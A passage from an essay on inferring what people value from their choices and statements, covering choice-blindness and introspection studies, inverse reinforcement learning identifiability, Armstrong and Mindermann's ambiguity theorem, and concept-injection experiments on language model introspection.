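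The case is weaker for the kind of picture Johansson and colleagues used. In a second experiment with black-and-white faces, 23 participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had let pass. Identifying a swap afterwards also doesn't prove that someone noticed it at the time, since a person who remembers her original choice can work out that she defended the wrong photograph. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not fully apply to experiments with live card tricks, where a participant who trusts her memory has to doubt what she sees or accuse the experimenter.

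Their criticism supports people's self-knowledge but casts some doubt on their sincerity. Eight of the ten silent participants said they had made up reasons for the picture in front of them. They knew what they had chosen, but anyone who believed their explanations would have been misled.

It is also unclear how far this applies to choices people care about. Few people have a deep preference between two strangers' faces, and someone who is nearly indifferent has little preference to be wrong about. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85% of the swaps. But *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that making choices more personally relevant did not change the effect.

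### Comparing reports with choices

A more direct test is to ask people how much each feature of an option mattered to them and compare their answers with their choices. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies that did this, with 1,144 people in total. In the main task, each participant made 100 choices, each between two rental homes that differed in nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. In another version, participants chose between real films and had to watch the trailer for one they had picked.

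The researchers estimated each person's weights from her choices and calculated their correlation with the weights she reported, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. About half the participants choosing homes had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without single-attribute participants the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, and their average guess was 0.44.

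People could score well by inferring their values from their own choices, as a stranger might. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to another person and paid this observer for accurately describing the chooser's weights. The choosers still did better, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, even without being paid for accuracy. Observers who were demographically similar to the chooser did no better than other observers, which counts against the idea that choosers succeed by applying theories about people like themselves.

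Participants knew less about their method of choosing. Some people add up all the weighted attributes, while others take shortcuts, such as considering only one attribute or counting how many attributes favor each option. Between 35% and 47% of participants correctly described their whole method, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. Participants' accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. Questionnaires about how introspective they felt did not predict it, so an observer can't identify reliable reporters by asking people how much insight they have.

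In a student thesis, Farber (2026) found less agreement between people's choices and their reports. She or he had 471 people make 27 choices between foods that varied in nine attributes, and then rank the attributes. The attribute that mattered most in their choices matched the one they ranked first for only 12.9% of participants, barely above the 11% expected by chance. Part of the disagreement may come from errors in estimating the weights people gave each attribute, since Morris and colleagues found in simulations that measuring one person's weights accurately took many choices. Taste in food may also be harder to describe than taste in homes whose attributes are listed in a table.

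#### What the estimated weights assume

Nobody can look up a person's true weights, so the comparison relies on a model of how she chooses. In the standard version, a home with attributes a₁ to a₉ has the value

V(a) = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₉a₉,

and she tends to take the home with the higher value. The researchers look for the weights w that best predict her choices.

Her negated twin, who has every weight reversed and tends to choose the home with the *lower* value, would make the same 100 choices. But a correlation of 0.80 between the reported and estimated weights would become −0.80. The high correlation therefore supports the accuracy of the reports only under the assumption that people tend to choose what they value more.

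The choice of model also matters in more ordinary cases. Suppose a woman choosing between two homes notes only which is better on each attribute, and gives size a weight of 1 and the other eight attributes 0.1 each. The eight add up to 0.8, so they can never outweigh size, and she chooses exactly as if size were all she cared about. If she says the other attributes mattered a little, a researcher who assumes she used only one attribute will mark her report as partly wrong.

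Morris and colleagues argue that any faults in their models add noise, so people's true accuracy is probably higher than the study estimates. That holds if the errors in the model are unrelated to the errors in the reports. But the researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and someone following this instruction might adopt a simple rule that she can easily describe. Her report would then be accurate about the experiment but a poor guide to how she would choose a real home. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the weights people use in such a task may differ from those they use in life.

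Even a correct weight may not reflect something a person values. If researchers fitted this model to the stocking shoppers and included position among the attributes, "being on the right" would get a large positive weight, which most people would call a bias. A shopper who learned to report that weight accurately would know more about how she chooses, but she would not have learned that she values a stocking's being on the right.

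### When the experimenter sets the weights

Researchers can set the weights themselves when they study a machine. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI language models released in 2024. They invented 100 characters who each made one type of decision, such as Macbeth, who chose between condos. For each character they drew five random weights between −100 and 100, one per attribute, and used them to work out which option the character would pick in each of 50 choices. They trained the models on these 5,000 choices but never showed them the weights.

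The trained models then made new choices for the characters, and the weights estimated from these choices correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the weights the researchers had set. In separate conversations, where the models could not see their earlier choices, the researchers asked them how heavily they were weighing each attribute. These reports correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights estimated from their choices. Without the training, the same models' reports correlated at 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what condo buyers like does not explain the result.

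Further training on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also raised the correlations for new characters, whose preferences nobody had trained into the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

This experiment supports Morris and colleagues' method. The training choices came from a weighted sum, and fitting a weighted sum to the models' later choices nearly recovered the original weights. The researchers also knew which direction counted as better, because they had generated every choice by picking the option with the higher score.

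Unlike with the models, nobody set the tea drinker's weights, and no record exists of the rule that produced her tastes. She may also want to think well of herself, whereas a model describing Macbeth's taste in condos is reporting a rule for a character it has learned to imitate. Plunkett and colleagues note that the trained models' reports were about as accurate as the best human results, but people and models could reach similar scores through different processes.

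It is also unclear how the models produced their reports. Training them to choose by certain weights may have made them disposed to describe those weights without introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, say the experiment had strong controls but raise the same doubt, that the models may be retrieving stored knowledge about themselves instead of monitoring a decision as they make it. They also re-examined other experiments, in which models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' own internal activity. Simple classifiers given only the input did just as well, so the models need not have used any information about their internal activity.

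If we only want to learn what a speaker values, stored knowledge is as good as introspection while it remains accurate. The difference would matter after the speaker's values changed, because stored knowledge can go out of date. Morris and colleagues suggest a related test for people, in which an experimenter alters how someone chooses in a way she could not predict, for instance with subtle visual cues, and sees whether her reports change to match. The experimenter could then know what had changed in her choosing, but not what she valued to begin with.

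### Reports as commitments

All these experiments treat a report as a description, right or wrong, of something that already exists. The American philosopher Richard Moran argued in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) that this view leaves out what is special about speaking for oneself. If someone asks the tea drinker whether she thinks it will rain, she looks at the sky rather than examining her mind. Her answer settles what she thinks because it is her own conclusion about the weather. Similarly, a woman who asks herself whether she wants to keep her job may be deciding what to want by weighing the reasons for and against staying.

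Moran contrasts such an avowal with what a person knows about herself only from evidence. A patient might accept her analyst's evidence that she resents her brother, yet be unable to say "I resent him" as her own view of how he has treated her. She knows of her resentment as she might know of someone else's. On this account, a sincere avowal partly makes an attitude one's own. The philosopher Victoria McGeer added in the 1990s that people often make their statements about themselves true by living up to them.

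If this is right, comparing reports with earlier choices may sometimes be the wrong test. The comparison is fair in Morris and colleagues' work because they asked how people *had* chosen. But when someone says "I value my health", what she does next may be the better comparison. This would also slightly change how we interpret choice blindness. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note earlier findings that, immediately after the choice, people can come to like the swapped option more. Some of them may have talked themselves into a preference that began as a mistake.

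The commitment view suits some values better than others. A woman can commit herself to honesty or to her job, but she can't make herself enjoy tea by declaring that she does. Where the view applies, an observer has less need to assume that she knows her own values, because there may be no settled fact for her to get wrong before she makes up her mind. The observer still has to assume that her words sincerely express a commitment, since her negated twin also says "I value my health" and takes the same walks afterwards. On this view, the questioner also has more influence than a listener, because asking the question may help to create the value.

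### Values in the questions people ask themselves

If the philosopher Sara Aronowitz is right, someone can be sincere and wholeheartedly committed and still overlook part of what she values. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, she describes Masha, who grew up keeping Jewish religious law and later became an atheist. Masha's speech, conscious thoughts and feelings are now secular. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself "Should I have meat or dairy?", which can lead her to a different meal than asking "Spicy or not?" would.

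To plan, people have to divide endless possibilities into a few options and outcomes. Aronowitz calls this division a state space, and it can carry information about goals. Suppose three robots in a hedge maze have different jobs. One trims the hedges, one finds the way out and one clears obstacles. The trimmer has to represent the height of the hedges, the navigator needs only a floor plan, and the robot clearing obstacles must keep track of how heavy things are. An onlooker could guess each robot's job from its state space alone.

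The designer derived the robots' divisions from the robots' goals, so the divisions only reflect what the robots are for. Aronowitz argues that many human divisions come from other sources, including language, culture and a person's past. In one experiment she cites, French speakers watching a film were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when someone changed direction, in line with how the two languages describe movement. Since people's current goals don't fully determine how they divide up the world, she concludes that the divisions are themselves part of what people value. On her account, Masha is ambivalent and could resolve the conflict by changing either her planning habits or her stated values.

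One could accept the evidence but reject this conclusion. The French speakers' divisions also come from something other than their current goals, yet hardly anyone would say that French speakers value changes of direction. Masha's question might likewise be a leftover habit rather than a value. Aronowitz says she knows of no study that has tested whether past values survive in this way. Even if they do, an observer could attribute the meat-or-dairy question to Masha's planner, as a habit that distorts her choices, or to her reward function, as something she still cares about. Her lunches would be the same either way, so counting the division as a value is another normative assumption.

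The case shows a limit of the usual tests. Morris and colleagues gave every participant the same nine attributes, so they could not detect a value that lies in what a person thinks to consider. Asking Masha whether she values religious law would miss it too, because she would sincerely say no. Ericsson and Simon's method might do better. If she planned her lunch aloud, she would probably say "meat or dairy?" without being asked. She could then disown the question as a habit. On Moran's view, that would largely settle what she values, while on Aronowitz's view, she would still care about the distinction as long as she planned her meals around it.

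## Combining what people say with what they choose

An observer who trusts neither a woman's choices nor her words might still hope to learn what she values by combining them, much as a navigator finds a ship's position from bearings on two lighthouses. The navigator has to know where each lighthouse stands, and the observer likewise has to know how the woman's choices and words each relate to her values.

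To infer values this way, the observer has to know something about the planners, the ways the woman's values might produce her choices and statements. Suppose the observer considers a certain range of planners for her choices. Her choices are then compatible with any reward function that at least one of these planners would turn into what she does. Her statements are compatible with another set of reward functions, which depends on how the observer thinks values might produce statements. If the observer's assumptions are right, her true reward function is in both sets. If the observer allows every conceivable planner for speech, then by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem her statements rule out nothing, and the reward functions in both sets are just those compatible with her choices.

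### Two people with the same tastes

The best mathematical support for combining sources comes from work on learning one reward function from several agents. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch study agents who choose with some randomness but favor actions with a higher total value, meaning the immediate reward plus the discounted rewards expected later.

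Even when an observer knows that an agent chooses in exactly this way, one agent's choices aren't enough to determine the rewards. With n situations and k actions in each, there are n × k rewards to find. The probabilities of the actions in each situation must add up to 1, so they provide only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n unknowns. The rewards remain ambiguous because each choice depends on both what the agent gets now and what she expects to get later, and the observer sees only the combined effect.

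The tea drinker's evening coffee can illustrate this, with invented numbers. Let c be how much more she enjoys coffee than tea, d how much a sleepless night costs her, and γ how heavily tomorrow weighs with her tonight. In this model, the natural logarithm of her odds of choosing coffee is

ln(P(coffee)/P(tea)) = c − γd.

Suppose γ is 0.5 and she chooses coffee 73% of the time, which makes the left side 1. Then c = 1 and d = 0 would fit, and so would c = 3.5 and d = 5. Now suppose her sister has the same tastes but more patience, with a γ of 0.9, and chooses coffee 27% of the time. This gives a second equation, c − 0.9d = −1. Only c = 3.5 and d = 5 satisfy both.

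Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that if two agents differ enough in their patience or their environments, at most one reward function fits both, apart from a constant added to every reward. If none fits, some assumption was false, possibly the assumption that the agents share a reward function.

The estimate is also less precise when the agents are more alike. If the sister's γ were 0.51, an error of 0.1 in estimating either woman's log-odds would change the estimate of d by 10. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give a test for whether two agents differ enough. It requires only the rank of a matrix built from the agents' discount rates and environments. They tried 100 randomly generated problems, each with 18 situations and five actions, and the two agents passed in all of them.

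Rolland and colleagues also prove that sometimes no number of agents is enough, because part of the environment changes regardless of what anyone does. The tea drinker may love rain or hate it, but she can't affect the weather, so her choices may not show which. In a simulated grid with changing winds, they found that a fifth agent added no information beyond the first four. The reward function they recovered was wrong, but it still led to the best behavior under new winds. Similarly, someone helping the tea drinker may not need to know how she feels about rain, since the helper can't change the weather either.

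Limiting what someone could value also helps identify what they do value. In a model of a firm's investments, Rolland and colleagues could recover the rewards exactly after assuming that they were a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, all of which were known. This is a normative assumption about the reward function because it rules out in advance that the firm's managers care about anything else.

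### Speech and choice as the two agents

One woman's choices and statements could replace the two sisters in this calculation. At ten in the evening, the tea drinker gives tomorrow half its weight. Suppose that when someone asks her at leisure whether the coffee is worth a sleepless night, she gives both their full weight, so her answer expresses c − d. She says it isn't, and rates the difference at −1.5 in the same units as her choices. Combined with c − 0.5d = 1 from her evening choices, this again gives c = 3.5 and d = 5.

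Combining her words with her choices is informative because she speaks more patiently than she chooses. If she had only predicted that she would probably have the coffee, her words would have given us the first equation again. Speech could also reveal values that choices can't, since she can say she loves rain whatever the weather. But we couldn't check such a statement against her choices, so the conclusion would depend entirely on the assumption about how she speaks.

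The calculation fails if the observer doesn't know one of the planners. If she may be saying whatever sounds prudent, regardless of her values, the observer can't use the second equation, and c = 1 and d = 0 is possible again. If the observer instead doesn't know how she chooses, the observer can't use the first equation, and she might like both drinks equally and mildly dislike lying awake (c = 0 and d = 1.5).

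Even limited doubt about the planners can change the answer completely. If each planner may be normal or reversed, four accounts fit, as in the example of the man with the sword.

| Choosing | Speaking | c | d | What she values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 3.5 | 5 | Coffee, but a night's sleep more |
| Normal | Reversed | 0.5 | −1 | Coffee slightly, and lying awake |
| Reversed | Normal | −0.5 | 1 | Tea slightly, and a night's sleep |
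| Reversed | Reversed | −3.5 | −5 | Tea, but lying awake more |

Another choice can rule out the middle two rows. Suppose the café starts serving decaffeinated coffee that tastes the same to her, and she chooses it over tea 97% of the time, which gives log-odds of about 3.5. The decaffeinated coffee doesn't keep her awake, so c is 3.5 if she chooses normally and −3.5 if she chooses backwards. Only the first and last rows are consistent with this. If she chose the decaffeinated coffee only half the time, no row would fit, and the observer would know that an assumption was wrong, but not which one.

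Her two choices alone would have fixed c and d up to a complete reversal. Her statement adds only that her planners match. Morris and colleagues found agreement between reports and choices, which suggests that people's planners often do match. The observer still has to assume that one of her planners is normal to rule out her negated twin in the last row.

### Asking people what they expect

Many economists who combine statements with choices ask people about their beliefs instead of their values. Suppose someone gives up a sure payoff of 10 for what she believes is a chance q of winning a prize worth v to her. If she maximizes her expected gain, her choice shows only that qv is greater than 10. The prize must be worth more than 20 to her if she thinks the chance is 0.5, and more than 100 if she thinks it is 0.1. An observer who asks her for q and trusts her answer can tell these cases apart.

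Economists have usually filled this gap by assuming that people's expectations are correct. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) calls that assumption implausible, because people forming expectations face the same problems of limited data as economists. The assumption can also lead to false conclusions about what people value. Suppose students ignore their own ability when they estimate what a degree would earn them. A researcher who assumes they take it into account may wrongly conclude from their choices that they don't care about earnings.

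His second example is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to share a sum of money and a responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that proposers value fairness. Manski considers proposers with one of two aims and one of three beliefs about how responders will react. One aim is to get as much money as possible. The other is to maximize the product of the two players' payoffs, which gives both equal importance. For a sum of $100, their best offers are as follows.

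| What the proposer expects | Offer if he wants money for himself | Offer if he values fairness |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of acceptance rises from ½ for an offer of nothing to certainty at $50 | $25 | $50 |
| It rises from 0 to certainty at $50 | $50 | $50 |
| It rises from 0 to certainty at $100 | $50 | $67 |

Four of the six proposers offer half, including two who want the money for themselves. If a proposer truthfully reported his expectations, his offer would reveal his aim in the first and third rows, but not in the second, where both aims lead to the same offer.

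Manski recommends asking people what probabilities they assign to different outcomes and combining their answers with data on their choices. In one study he describes, Delavande asked young women in Chicago how effective they thought various contraceptives were and what side effects they expected, then used their answers and choices to estimate what mattered to them. The women's expectations could be medically wrong, as long as they acted on them.

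The risks people state in surveys can be far from the actual rates, and people may not act on the numbers they give. In 1994, American workers put their average chance of being burgled in the coming year at 16% to 17%, but a year later only 3% to 5% of a similar sample reported a burglary. The workers may have sincerely believed in the higher risk and bought locks because of it. American teenagers aged 15 and 16 put their average chance of dying before the age of 20 at about 20%, when the historical rate was 0.4%. It is hard to believe that they lived as if one in five of them would soon be dead. If an observer inferred their values from a risky choice, the answer would differ by a factor of about fifty depending on whether they had acted on the 20% or the 0.4%. Manski notes a suggestion that some people say "50 percent" when they mean that they have no idea, and he proposes letting them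 answer with a range.

Unlike reports of values, reports of expectations can be checked against later events. An experimenter can therefore pay people by a scoring rule that earns them the most on average when they state the probabilities they actually believe. This encourages honesty only in people who want the money and pursue it sensibly, so it depends on an assumption about the planner.

Researchers can also assume what people value and infer their beliefs from their choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a study that assumed professional tennis players wanted to win and used their choice of serve to infer how likely they thought each serve was to succeed. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers a person who rates an AI system's work and overlooks a security flaw in its code. An observer can sometimes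 still infer what she values from her mistaken ratings, but only if the observer knows what she thought she was rating.

### The scale of an answer

A rating of −1.5 could determine the tea drinker's values only because it was in the same units as her choices. Economists have long argued, mostly about happiness surveys, over whether answers on rating scales have known units.

Suppose two groups rate their happiness on a scale from 1 to 3. Everyone in the first group answers 2. Half of the second group answers 1 and the other half 3. Which group is happier on average depends on how much happiness each answer represents.

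| Happiness represented by answers 1, 2 and 3 | Average of the first group | Average of the second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 10 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 1, 2, 2.1 | 2 | 1.55 |

All three versions keep the answers in the same order, and the survey can't show which is right.

In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) argue that nearly all comparisons of average happiness have this problem, even if everyone uses the scale in the same way. One group certainly has the higher average if, for every level of happiness, a larger share of that group than of the other group is above that level. But each survey answer covers a range of levels and doesn't show where people fall within it, so the conditions for a certain ranking are very strong. They examined nine prominent areas of happiness research and rejected those conditions in every one.

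Assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group solves the problem only if the curves are equally wide. Suppose one group has an average of 1 and a variance of 1, the other has an average of 0 and a variance of 2, and we replace each person's score x with e³ˣ. This keeps everyone in the same order but stretches the top of the scale. For a bell curve with average μ and variance σ², the new average is e raised to the power 3μ + 4.5σ². This gives e^7.5 for the first group and e^9 for the second, so the second group now has the higher average. Bond and Lang use the same kind of rescaling to show that the data can't be used to determine whether men have become happier relative to women. They reach the same conclusion about the Easterlin paradox, the finding that economic growth doesn't seem to make a country's people happier over time.

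Critics reply that a possible scale may still be unlikely. To put the second group at 5.5 in the table, the step from 2 to 3 must be eight times as large as the step from 1 to 2. Andrew Oswald (2008), in *On the Curvature of the Reporting Function from Objective Reality to Subjective Feelings*, tested how people use scales by asking them how tall they felt and comparing their answers with their measured heights. The relationship was close to a straight line. But *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025), a review of the dispute, cites studies in which plausible-looking results changed sign once researchers allowed for uneven scales. People may also use a happiness scale differently from a height scale, because they can check their height by measuring it.

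Another method directly measures how each person uses the scale. Gary King and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, asked people in China and Mexico to rate how much say they had in their government, and then to rate several fictional characters on the same scale. The Chinese respondents reported having more say than the Mexican respondents did, but the order reversed after King and colleagues used the character ratings to adjust for differences in how people used the scale. This correction assumes that people judge themselves by the same standard as the characters, and that everyone understands the characters' situations alike. These assumptions are weaker than assuming that everyone uses the scale the same way, but they are still assumptions about how what people say relates to what is true of them.

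An observer can also use the direction of a report and ignore its size. Suppose the observer trusts the tea drinker when she says that the coffee isn't worth a sleepless night, but ignores her rating of −1.5. Then c is less than d. Her choices imply that c − 0.5d = 1, so both c and d must be greater than 2. This rules out the account on which she doesn't mind lying awake.

The exact figure of 1 also depends on an assumption, because choices have an unknown scale too. As *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) explains, multiplying all of a person's scores by some number can leave her choices unchanged if the randomness in her choices grows to match. Without knowing how random the tea drinker's choices are, the observer learns from them only that c is greater than half of d. Her statement adds that c is less than d. So she values the coffee less than a night's sleep, but more than half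 as much. This conclusion requires no scale for either source, but it does require the right sign for both and a correct figure for her patience.

### Small mistakes about the planner

Nobody knows exactly how patient a real person is. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, calculated how wrong inferred values can be when the assumed planner is slightly wrong. Their measure of error runs from 0, when the true and inferred reward functions rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders.

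They prove that any mistake, however small, about how much someone discounts the future or how the environment responds to their actions can lead to an error of about 0.5 or more. For example, suppose a treat is worth 999 to a woman now but will lead to a loss of 2,000 tomorrow. She gives tomorrow half the weight of today, so the total is 999 − 1,000 = −1 and she tends to avoid the treat. An observer who knows about the loss but thinks she gives tomorrow a weight of 0.51 will infer that the treat is worth 1,019 to her now, since 1,019 − 1,020 is also −1. Anyone who later combines this figure with her true weight of 0.5 will get 1,019 − 1,000 = 19 and offer her a treat that she would rather avoid.

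This is a worst case, and few treats involve huge gains and losses that almost cancel out. The theorem covers every mathematically possible reward function, including very strange ones. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out some of these functions in advance might avoid the problem, but the observer would have to be sure that the true one wasn't among them.

Another of their theorems shows that, for the standard models of noisy choice, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can produce almost the largest possible error in the inferred preferences. This is often less serious than it sounds, because the measure of error compares rankings and doesn't account for how strongly a person feels about them. If a woman takes tea 50.1% of the time, a slight miscount could make it 49.9% and reverse the inferred preference, for an error of 1. But she hardly cares which drink she gets, so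 the mistake would matter very little to her. In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models of people's biases caused large errors in the inferred rewards, but more accurate models reduced them, which gives some reason to keep improving the models.

Some mistakes about the planner are harmless when an observer infers values from choices alone. In the standard models, misjudging how random someone's choices are changes only the units of her scores. Such mistakes are no longer harmless when the observer combines choices with reports. Suppose the tea drinker exaggerates when she speaks, so that her rating of −1.5 should have been −0.75. Then c is 2.75 and d is 3.5, instead of 3.5 and 5. On a night when she can sleep late the next morning, lying awake might be only three quarters as bad for her. A helper who counted that harm in full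 and took her rating literally would calculate 3.5 − 3.75 = −0.25 and bring her tea. The correct calculation is 2.75 − 2.625 = 0.125, so she would be slightly better off with coffee.

More choices could reveal the exaggeration. If she took decaffeinated coffee over tea 94% of the time, c would be about 2.75. Her evening choices would then imply that d is 3.5, and the observer could work out that she doubles her ratings. Horter and colleagues describe earlier methods that also allow for people being more reliable in some kinds of feedback than in others, such as comparing two options, demonstrating a task or correcting a robot. The observer can calibrate what the tea drinker says only by assuming that her choices follow a known rule.

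Recent research has made such inferences easier to compute, but they still rest on the assumption that the person chooses as the model says. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) reduces the task to standard statistical steps and limits the error that comes from having too little data. If the assumption is false, the method still produces a definite reward function, which can look plausible without being hers. According to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, when a model of travelers leaves something out, the inferred rewards can include the effects of their beliefs and constraints. A woman who walks the long way round because she thinks a bridge is closed may appear to enjoy long walks.

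Other researchers try to draw conclusions that hold for every account that still fits the evidence. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions an AI system might take in a new situation when its past behavior leaves its beliefs about the world and its rewards uncertain. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that some predictions about a changed environment are the same for all the reward functions that fit the data. The tea drinker's helper could use this approach to decide whether to serve her decaffeinated coffee in the evening. It suits her on both accounts in which she likes coffee and sleep, whether or not she exaggerates, but her negated twin would prefer tea or, failing that, coffee that keeps her awake.

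## Evidence about how an answer is produced

The tea drinker and her negated twin do and say the same things in every situation, so an observer can't tell them apart by their choices or statements. But a policy specifies only what a person does, not the steps in her brain that lead to it. Different steps can produce the same behavior, so an observer who could follow those steps would have evidence outside the scope of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

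### Alice's hand

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker hand. Alice must call or fold, after which the hand ends and the winner takes the money. She holds two kings, and the five shared cards include another king and two tens, which gives her a full house. Of the 990 pairs of cards that Bob could hold, only the other two tens would beat her, but he has been playing as confidently as if he had them. Alice calls. She may want to win Bob's money, or she may be attracted to him and hope to flatter him by letting him win a large pot. Her call is consistent with either goal, even though the two are exact opposites in this hand.

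Now suppose that an observer can read the program that Alice runs, and that it is one of these two.

| | Program I | Program II |
|---|---|---|
| How it estimates her chance of winning | From her cards and the shared cards | From Bob's behavior |
| The estimate in this hand | Above one half | Below one half |
| Its rule | Call if the estimate is above one half, otherwise fold | Call if the estimate is below one half, otherwise fold |
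| What she seems to want | Money | Bob |

Observing more hands could also help distinguish the two programs. If Alice called after glimpsing four tens in Bob's favor, most people would conclude that she wanted to lose. But she would make the same call if she wanted the money and always did the opposite of what would win it. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people already make a huge number of normative assumptions when they judge one another this way.

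### What the variables mean

Both programs are easy to interpret because their variables have helpful names. If the estimate in Program I were just called x, a computer would run the program in exactly the same way, calculating x from the cards and calling whenever x was above one half. We could then read x as Alice's chance of winning, in which case she wants the money and judges hands well, or as her chance of losing, in which case she wants to lose and judges hands exactly backwards.

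Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their example works only if the names mean what they seem to mean. Philosophers and computer scientists call this the symbol grounding problem, the question of what connects a symbol inside a system to something outside it. The problem is harder for a human Alice, because the patterns of activity in her brain have no names.

The stranger who heard "I want tea" in an unknown language had a similar problem. He could offset a different assumption about the word with a different assumption about the speaker, and the observer can do the same with x and Alice's goal. Other speakers correct anyone who says "tea" for coffee, a check on meaning that isn't available for neurons. But an observer with access to the brain can see what makes x rise and what x causes. Since x is high when Alice's cards are strong, it is natural to read it as her chance of winning.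 The other reading makes her wrong about every hand, which is a reason against it under Lewis's principle of charity.

Preferences are harder to ground than estimates because an observer can compare an estimate of winning with how the hands turn out, but has no similar outcome to compare with a preference. Suppose that when the tea drinker considers her options, something in her brain takes the value 3 for tea and 1 for coffee, and a mechanism then selects the drink with the higher value. These values could equally measure how much she likes each drink or how much she dislikes it. On the first interpretation she takes the drink she likes more, and on the second she takes the one she dislikes more. Even a complete wiring diagram of her brain would therefore not rule out the negated twin, just as knowing the two-button machine's whole program did not rule out any of its three descriptions.

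One of Armstrong's readers objected that a similar argument would prove that computers have no files. A full physical description of a hard disk doesn't mention files, yet anyone can find them with a rough definition such as "what you see in the file viewer". A rough definition of values, such as "what a person's actions mostly promote", might let us find values in the same way. The objection is reasonable, but that definition is a normative assumption that doesn't come from a physical description of the brain.

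### A detector for lies about values

In *Using lying to detect human values*, Armstrong proposes training a lie detector on statements of fact and then applying it to statements about values. This would make use of the process behind speech without first decoding it. He begins by observing that people who claim values they plainly lack often give themselves away with a grimace or a hesitation. He then asks why lying about values would leave any trace if nobody can check a person's values even in principle.

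He answers that people have a model of their own values, so their values feel to them like facts, and that misstating a value therefore triggers the same reactions as misstating a fact. This is why he assumes that lies about values look like lies about facts.

An experimenter could test part of this assumption by asking volunteers to misstate their tastes on purpose and checking whether a detector trained on facts catches them. Success would show that the detector works on people who know they are lying, but it would still miss people who believe their own false reports.

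Suppose that 100 people say they care more about charity than about holidays, and that 60 are right, 10 are lying and 30 are sincerely mistaken. A perfect lie detector would remove the 10 liars, but a third of the remaining statements would still be false. It would also pass the negated twin, who has no wish to deceive. The detector can therefore support the assumption that people are sincere, but the observer must still assume that they know what they value and that their planner isn't reversed.

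### Preferences in mental models

Armstrong has also suggested looking for preferences in the mental models people use when they compare options. The tea drinker passing a café may briefly imagine having tea and having coffee, and find one better. He calls any such judgment a basic preference. She might rank two outcomes this way, or judge that an action is a mistake, that some behavior is foolish, or that a person is someone to fear. He includes judgments she would have made in ordinary situations that never arose, but excludes those that only drugs or brain surgery could produce. Many of these preferences will conflict, so he adds a procedure for weighing and combining them, and admits that some of its details are arbitrary.

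This definition partly uses the process behind behavior, which an account based on policies ignores. If the woman's brain compares a night's sleep with a cup of coffee, the indifferent planner, which acts by a fixed routine whatever she values, misdescribes how she works. The theorem allows that planner because it requires only that a pair produce the right behavior. An observer can exclude it by also requiring the pair to match the steps in her brain. That requirement doesn't exclude her negated twin, because the observer still has to decide which state in her mental model means "better" and which means "worse".

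Armstrong uses the idea of a self-model to explain why people agree about each other's values even though behavior doesn't determine them. On his account, people have similar mental machinery for working out what others want, and they turn the same machinery on themselves. Suppose E is the conclusion this machinery reaches, h is the tea drinker's history as others see it, and h* is the same history as she knows it, including her private deliberations. Then

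E_sister(h) ≈ E_waiter(h) ≈ E_herself(h*).

Her sister and the waiter both conclude that she likes tea, and she agrees. They also predict her next order correctly, because the ability to predict people evolved alongside the ability to tell what they want.

This explains the agreement without contradicting the theorem, because the observers bring the missing assumption with them. But the sister and the waiter would also agree if they shared an error, so their agreement shows only that they interpret people alike. Their agreement with the woman is better evidence, provided that her model of herself is right about her values. Armstrong makes it right by definition, because he defines people's values using their self-models. Someone who thinks the woman could be wrong about her own taste would reject that definition. Armstrong also expects the machinery to fail for unfamiliar kinds of mind, and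 it differs somewhat between people and cultures.

### Changing a state and asking about it

The best way to test whether a self-description depends on an inner state is to change the state and see whether the description changes. Researchers can't do this precisely with a person's preferences, but they can do something similar with a language model. As the model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. To find the pattern for a concept such as bread, researchers take the activations from a prompt about bread and subtract the average activations from prompts about other words. They can then inject the concept by adding this pattern to the model's activations while it is doing something else.

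In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which the AI company Anthropic first released in 2025, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether they detected one. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named it correctly in about 20% of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the thought before using the word for it, so the model couldn't have inferred the concept from its own output. In 100 trials without an injected thought, the standard Claude models never reported one.

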